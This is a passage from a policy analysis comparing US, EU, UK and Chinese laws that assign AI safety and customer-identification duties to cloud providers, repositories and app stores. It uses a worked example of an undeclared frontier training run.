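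A ban on a particular customer lasts only until the customer finds a provider that doesn't know about it. To enforce bans, providers would need to share the names of banned customers as well as the number of chip-hours customers use. A customer listed by mistake could lose access everywhere at once, so a successful appeal would have to bind every provider that uses the list.

Cloud providers and model hosts can't enforce a ban on possessing any model, however small, that has a certain dangerous ability, or an order to recall weights that people have already downloaded. A government that wants to prevent harm from these models has to act on the developer before release or on the person who misuses the model. It can also protect the likely targets, for example by helping hospitals fix software flaws before criminals find them.

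## What legislators have tried

Governments have so far given cloud providers few safety duties. Two American attempts to make providers identify customers who train large models failed, and the laws now in force mostly regulate developers, exports or illegal content. The table compares the main measures.

| Measure and status | Who must check | What they check | Threshold | Power to refuse | Maximum penalty |
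|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal of January 2024, never final | Cloud providers | Foreign customers' identity and large training runs | Left to later rules | Only for unidentified customers, or by government order | Twice the value of the transaction; prison if wilful |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Operators of very large clusters | Customers' identity, payment and purpose | Enough computing for a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Must be able to shut a customer down | $50,000 for a first violation |
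| US remote access rule, in force since November 2026 | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Whether customers belong to companies based in 22 countries | 12 million units of processing performance | Must refuse without a licence | Export penalties, including prison |
| US Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House only | Left to the Commerce Department | Left to the department | Left to the department | Could require a licence | Export penalties, including prison |
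| EU AI Act, in force | Developers | Their own models | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | The Commission can order a model's withdrawal | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Digital Services Act, in force | Hosts | Notices of illegal content | None | Host removes the content or risks liability | 6 per cent of turnover |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Hosts that learn of a model | Whether it was made for child abuse images | None | Host must remove it to stay protected | Five years in prison |
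| China's deep synthesis and labelling rules, in force | App stores | Security assessments, registration and labels | None | Store can refuse or remove an app | Set by other laws |

None of the measures in force requires a cloud provider to look for an undeclared training run like the one in the opening case.

### The 2023 order and the cloud proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report their large training runs. It also directed the Commerce Department to write a rule that would make American cloud providers report large runs by foreign customers.

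The cloud rule also drew on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The Commerce Department's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), explains that these hackers can quickly move from one rented server to another. Many also rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

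The full wording is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. The proposal covered every American firm that rents out computing on which customers can run their own software, including through free trials and on bare-metal machines. It set no minimum size for the provider or the customer, so the identity checks would have applied to a foreign student renting one small server as well as to a foreign AI company.

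Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and the people who own them. It would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from. It would also have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its programme to the department every year. A provider with a good programme for preventing abuse could have asked to be excused from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs.

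The department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would be affected. The lower figure includes only the main providers, and the higher one adds every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't resell cloud computing. The department expected each firm, whether a small reseller or Amazon, to spend 80 hours of a manager's time designing its programme, at a cost of $9,440. Running the programme would have cost extra.

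### Objections to the proposal, and what survived

The department had already asked for comments on identity checks in 2021 and received 21 responses. Most commenters thought compliance would be expensive. Some expected skilled hackers to evade the checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. The commenters said providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method but had no common standard beyond that.

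The 2024 version added the training reports, which drew different objections. BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted the department to implement the two executive orders separately, work with other countries on a common reporting system, and drop the criminal penalties. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks despite their limits, but advised the department not to monitor AI models until allies had agreed to similar rules.

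That advice makes sense for a rule that applies only to foreigners. A foreign developer that dislikes American reporting rules can rent chips at home, and the department then learns nothing about its training. American developers would find it harder to move, but the proposal didn't cover them. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model.

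On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had told the department to require training reports. The department kept its authority to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers because a presidential notice that March, published by govinfo, extended the national emergency on which the 2021 order rests. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal that month.

The repeal also undercut a second proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required developers to report their large models and companies to report their large computing clusters. A cloud company would have had to report any large cluster it owned, regardless of who its customers were.

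### One reportable customer under the 2024 proposal

Suppose the January 2024 proposal had become law and the developer in the opening case were a Canadian company. On 1 March, it signs a contract to rent 30,000 H100 chips from an American provider. Training will run for 100 days, from 1 April to 9 July, and use 72 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth $144 million.

| Stage | What the provider would have to do | What the proposal left open |
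|---|---|---|
| Opening the account | Collect the customer's details and verify its identity and owners | Which documents are good enough |
| Signing the contract | Report within 15 days if it knows the customer could train a covered model | Which models are covered |
| During training | Describe in its yearly certificate how it detects such runs | How often it must look, and how many runs it may miss |
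| After reporting | Answer the department's further questions within 15 days | Whether training may continue in the meantime |
| Refusing service | Follow its own procedure for customers it cannot identify, and obey government orders | What to do about an identified customer that lies about its purpose |

The provider first has to find out whether the customer and all its owners are American. If they are, the proposal doesn't apply to the account. The Canadian developer might therefore set up a company in Delaware, which would count as American. If a Canadian individual controlled that company or owned at least a quarter of it, the provider would still have to identify that person. But the provider would have to report the training only if the company was acting "for, or on behalf of" a foreigner, and the proposal doesn't explain when a subsidiary does that.

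Next, the provider has to decide whether the planned model is covered. The department intended to set the technical conditions in later rules. Until it did, a model was covered under Executive Order 14110 if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second.

The Canadian run would satisfy the first part but probably not the second, because 30,000 H100s fall far below that speed at their published 16-bit peak. But at the highest peak Nvidia advertises, the same chips reach 1.2 × 10^20, which would make the run reportable. The order didn't specify which peak to use.

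If the department had replaced this test with a threshold of 10^26 operations alone, the provider would have to report by 16 March, about two weeks before training began. In the report, it would name the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, and give the dates and the type of chip. It would also describe any serious thefts or break-ins in the past four years and how the customer protects the model's weights. It would not have to explain how it made its estimate, or say whether anyone planned to test the model for dangerous abilities.

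But if the developer falsely says it is renting the chips to run a chatbot, the 15 days begin only when the provider has "knowledge" of the training. The proposal's definition of knowledge came from export law, where it includes being aware that something is highly probable. A provider that set a warning at a quarter of the threshold would be alerted on about 24 April. If it then realised what the customer was doing, it would have to report by early May. But the proposal didn't require such a warning. If a provider described a poor detection system in its yearly certificate, the department could only recommend improvements or ask for an audit.

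The report would not stop the training, because there was no waiting period and the provider did not need approval to continue. The department could impose a "special measure" prohibiting or restricting a foreign customer's account, but only if it found that the customer was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or supplying them to people who were. It could not impose one merely because a customer had failed to declare a training run.

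Even a justified special measure might have come too late. The text of the proposed rule gave providers 180 days to comply with one. If the department had acted on 16 March, the day it received the report, the provider could have kept serving the customer until 12 September, two months after the training finished. According to the explanation published with the rule, however, a special measure would take effect 30 days after publication, which would have interrupted the run in mid-April. The final rule would have had to resolve this conflict.

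The section on special measures gave customers no way to contest them. Customers the provider could not identify were slightly better off, because the provider's programme had to include some form of redress for them.

A provider that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In this case the maximum would be $288 million. A penalty that large would probably have led providers to file the needless reports that Takáts describes, unless the department reserved it for those that deliberately concealed a run.

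### California's duties for computing clusters

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required checks on American customers as well as foreign ones. The requirement would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one.

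The operator had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing and keep its records for seven years. It did not have to report anything unless the state's attorney general asked. It also had to be able to shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models, but the bill did not specify when it should do so.

The run in the opening case would exceed both limits, so the model would be covered. The provider would have to check the customer only if its cluster was large enough. At the published 16-bit peak, a connected cluster of 150,000 chips that included the 30,000 used in the run would qualify, but a cluster of only those 30,000 would not. A developer could therefore have avoided the check by renting from a smaller provider.

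The penalty was also weak. A cluster operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. For a provider earning $50 million from one customer, the first fine would be trivial, and no more than a thorough customer check might cost.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which puts its safety duties on developers and has no equivalent of the cluster checks. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish certain information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law's main provision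 on computing hardware is a plan for a public cluster.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its duties on large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires a cloud provider to check whether a developer renting 30,000 of its chips is complying.

### Export controls on rented chips

The American government has gone further when its concern is China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance to firms that supply AI chips to cloud companies. If the cloud company would use the chips to train models for a business based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, the supplier had to treat this as a warning sign of a prohibited military or weapons use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that the department could put a foreign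 firm that did such training on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology.

At the same time, the department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of worldwide chip licences that the Biden administration had published in January 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department sent its first replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March.

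The remote-access rule that followed in November formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the rule's limit of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 750 H100s. At the speed of the chips in the opening case, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. So the rule applies to far smaller customers than a safety rule for frontier training would, but only if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of 22 countries.

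According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule counts data centres that share work across a network as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between linked sites. The rule also applies to a firm in a third country that trains or supplies models for a company in a listed country. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, its chip supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. This gives the supplier a strong reason to refuse the sale, even though it may never have dealt with those customers.

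A safety law could usefully copy that presumption. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a provider that learned little about its customers might have claimed that it had no knowledge to report. The provider could not make that claim if the law presumed it had such knowledge whenever a large customer refused to declare its work.

Data centres that already served these companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes an exception for commercial systems that recommend products or posts, but anyone using it must notify the department. To apply the exception, a data centre has to know what its customer is running as well as who owns the customer,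 and many will presumably rely on what the customer tells them.

The rule's legal basis could be challenged. WilmerHale points out that the department earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department now claims its rules have prohibited this kind of service since October 2023. If a court agreed, companies that relied on the department's advice might have been breaking the law for three years.

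The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would extend the department's existing export powers to cover foreigners who use controlled chips remotely over a network, where the department finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This version of the bill has no computing threshold, list of customer checks or reporting duty. The department would have to write all of those and keep the responsible committees of Congress informed, but would not need their approval.

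The bill could also cover more places than the November rule, which applies to chips exported or transferred abroad and so mainly affects foreign data centres. The bill's definition covers remote access to a chip by a foreign person, which would appear to include a Chinese company using chips in Virginia. Both the provider and the customer could face penalties.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists that version as referred to the Banking Committee, which also received the House bill. In mid-November, WilmerHale still described the legislation as proposed. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

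These measures show that the American government is willing to make private firms investigate one another's customers. But whether they apply depends on the customer's nationality. Under the November rule, a data centre in Norway would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese weather forecaster. The rule would not restrict the Canadian developer in the example if it rented its chips there, however dangerous its model.

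### Developers, clouds and repositories in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models through their developers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The run in the opening case would pass that threshold on about its tenth day. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

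Under the Act, a cloud provider that only rents out the chips has no duty to check whether the developer has notified anyone. The developer's technical documents must state how much computing the training used, and the provider's billing records could confirm the figure, but the provider doesn't have to compare them. The Act sets a lower threshold than the vetoed California bill but has no equivalent of its customer checks.

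Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are of limited use against a developer the Commission doesn't know about, because they apply to the developer, not its cloud provider.

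Similarly, hosting a model, whether original or modified, doesn't by itself make a repository responsible for it under the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository as responsible for it. Another firm that modifies the model may become responsible for the modified version, usually when it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

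The EU's AI Act gives some checking duties to distributors, which are firms that make an AI system available in the EU without having developed or imported it. Before offering a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a distributor must confirm that it has the required European safety mark, declaration and instructions. The distributor must not offer the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. These duties do not apply yet. They also cover complete systems for particular uses, whereas model repositories mostly offer models.

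The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap. It treats cloud providers and repositories as hosts, so both must follow its rules on notices of illegal content. They must also tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A repository generally has further duties that a cloud provider storing a developer's private files does not, because the repository distributes files to the public.

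The Digital Services Act doesn't specify which models are illegal, however. A model that contains child abuse images clearly is, but it is less certain whether a repository must remove a general-purpose model because its developer failed to notify the Commission. Arguably it must, because the Act's definition of illegal content includes information that breaks EU law through its connection with an activity. But a repository can't tell from the file whether the developer notified the Commission. A public register of notified models would let it check in seconds.

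### Models made for abuse in Britain and the United States

Britain has taken a narrower approach, based on what a model is for. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. It would not cover a general image model just because someone could misuse it, so repositories would avoid the hardest predictions, which are about whether people will misuse general models.

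Like earlier British laws on illegal images, the bill protects hosts that do not know what they are storing. A host loses this protection if it learns that a file is such a tool and fails to remove it promptly. Repositories therefore have a clear duty to respond to a valid complaint, but little reason to check files before receiving one. An uploader who hides a model's purpose behind a code word would still benefit until somebody noticed.

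Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users can come across material that other users upload, which seems to include most model repositories. These services must assess the risk of child abuse material on their sites and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In November 2025 the British government proposed giving approved AI developers and child protection organisations the legal permission they need to test whether models can produce abuse images.

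American federal law deals with the images more directly than with the models. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of being notified. If a repository showed a fake nude picture of a real woman on a model's page, the law could require the repository to remove the picture but would not clearly require it to remove the model, which anyone could then use to make another.

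California has a more direct rule for repositories. Its AI Transparency Act requires large developers of image, video and audio generators to put hidden labels in what their systems produce. A 2025 amendment, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, bars download sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add these labels. A repository can check a model by generating a few pictures and looking for the label. But the word "knowingly" means it may not have to check, and a user who downloads a compliant model can often remove the code that adds the label.

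### App stores and platforms in China

China assigns more of this checking to intermediaries. Its rules on deep synthesis, which covers AI-generated text, images, sound and video, took effect in January 2023. App stores must review deep synthesis apps before listing them and check that they have completed any required security assessment and registered their algorithms with the authorities. Stores must act against apps that break the rules, and can refuse to list them, issue a warning, or suspend or remove them.

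This check is easy to delegate because the government has already made the difficult judgement about whether the model is safe. The store only has to ask for proof of registration. A cloud provider could similarly check that a developer had notified the government before training. However, the Chinese system depends on a state that examines AI services before the public can use them. Its assessments cover political content as well as safety, so a store that enforces registration also enforces censorship.

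Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also require app stores to ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check the developer's materials on labelling. Social media platforms must look for hidden labels in the files that users upload and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label, the platform marks the content as possibly AI-generated when the user says it was made with AI, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform itself finds signs of AI.

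These grades let a platform report weak evidence without treating it as proof. Separate boxes for declared and inferred training runs would do much the same in a cloud provider's reports.
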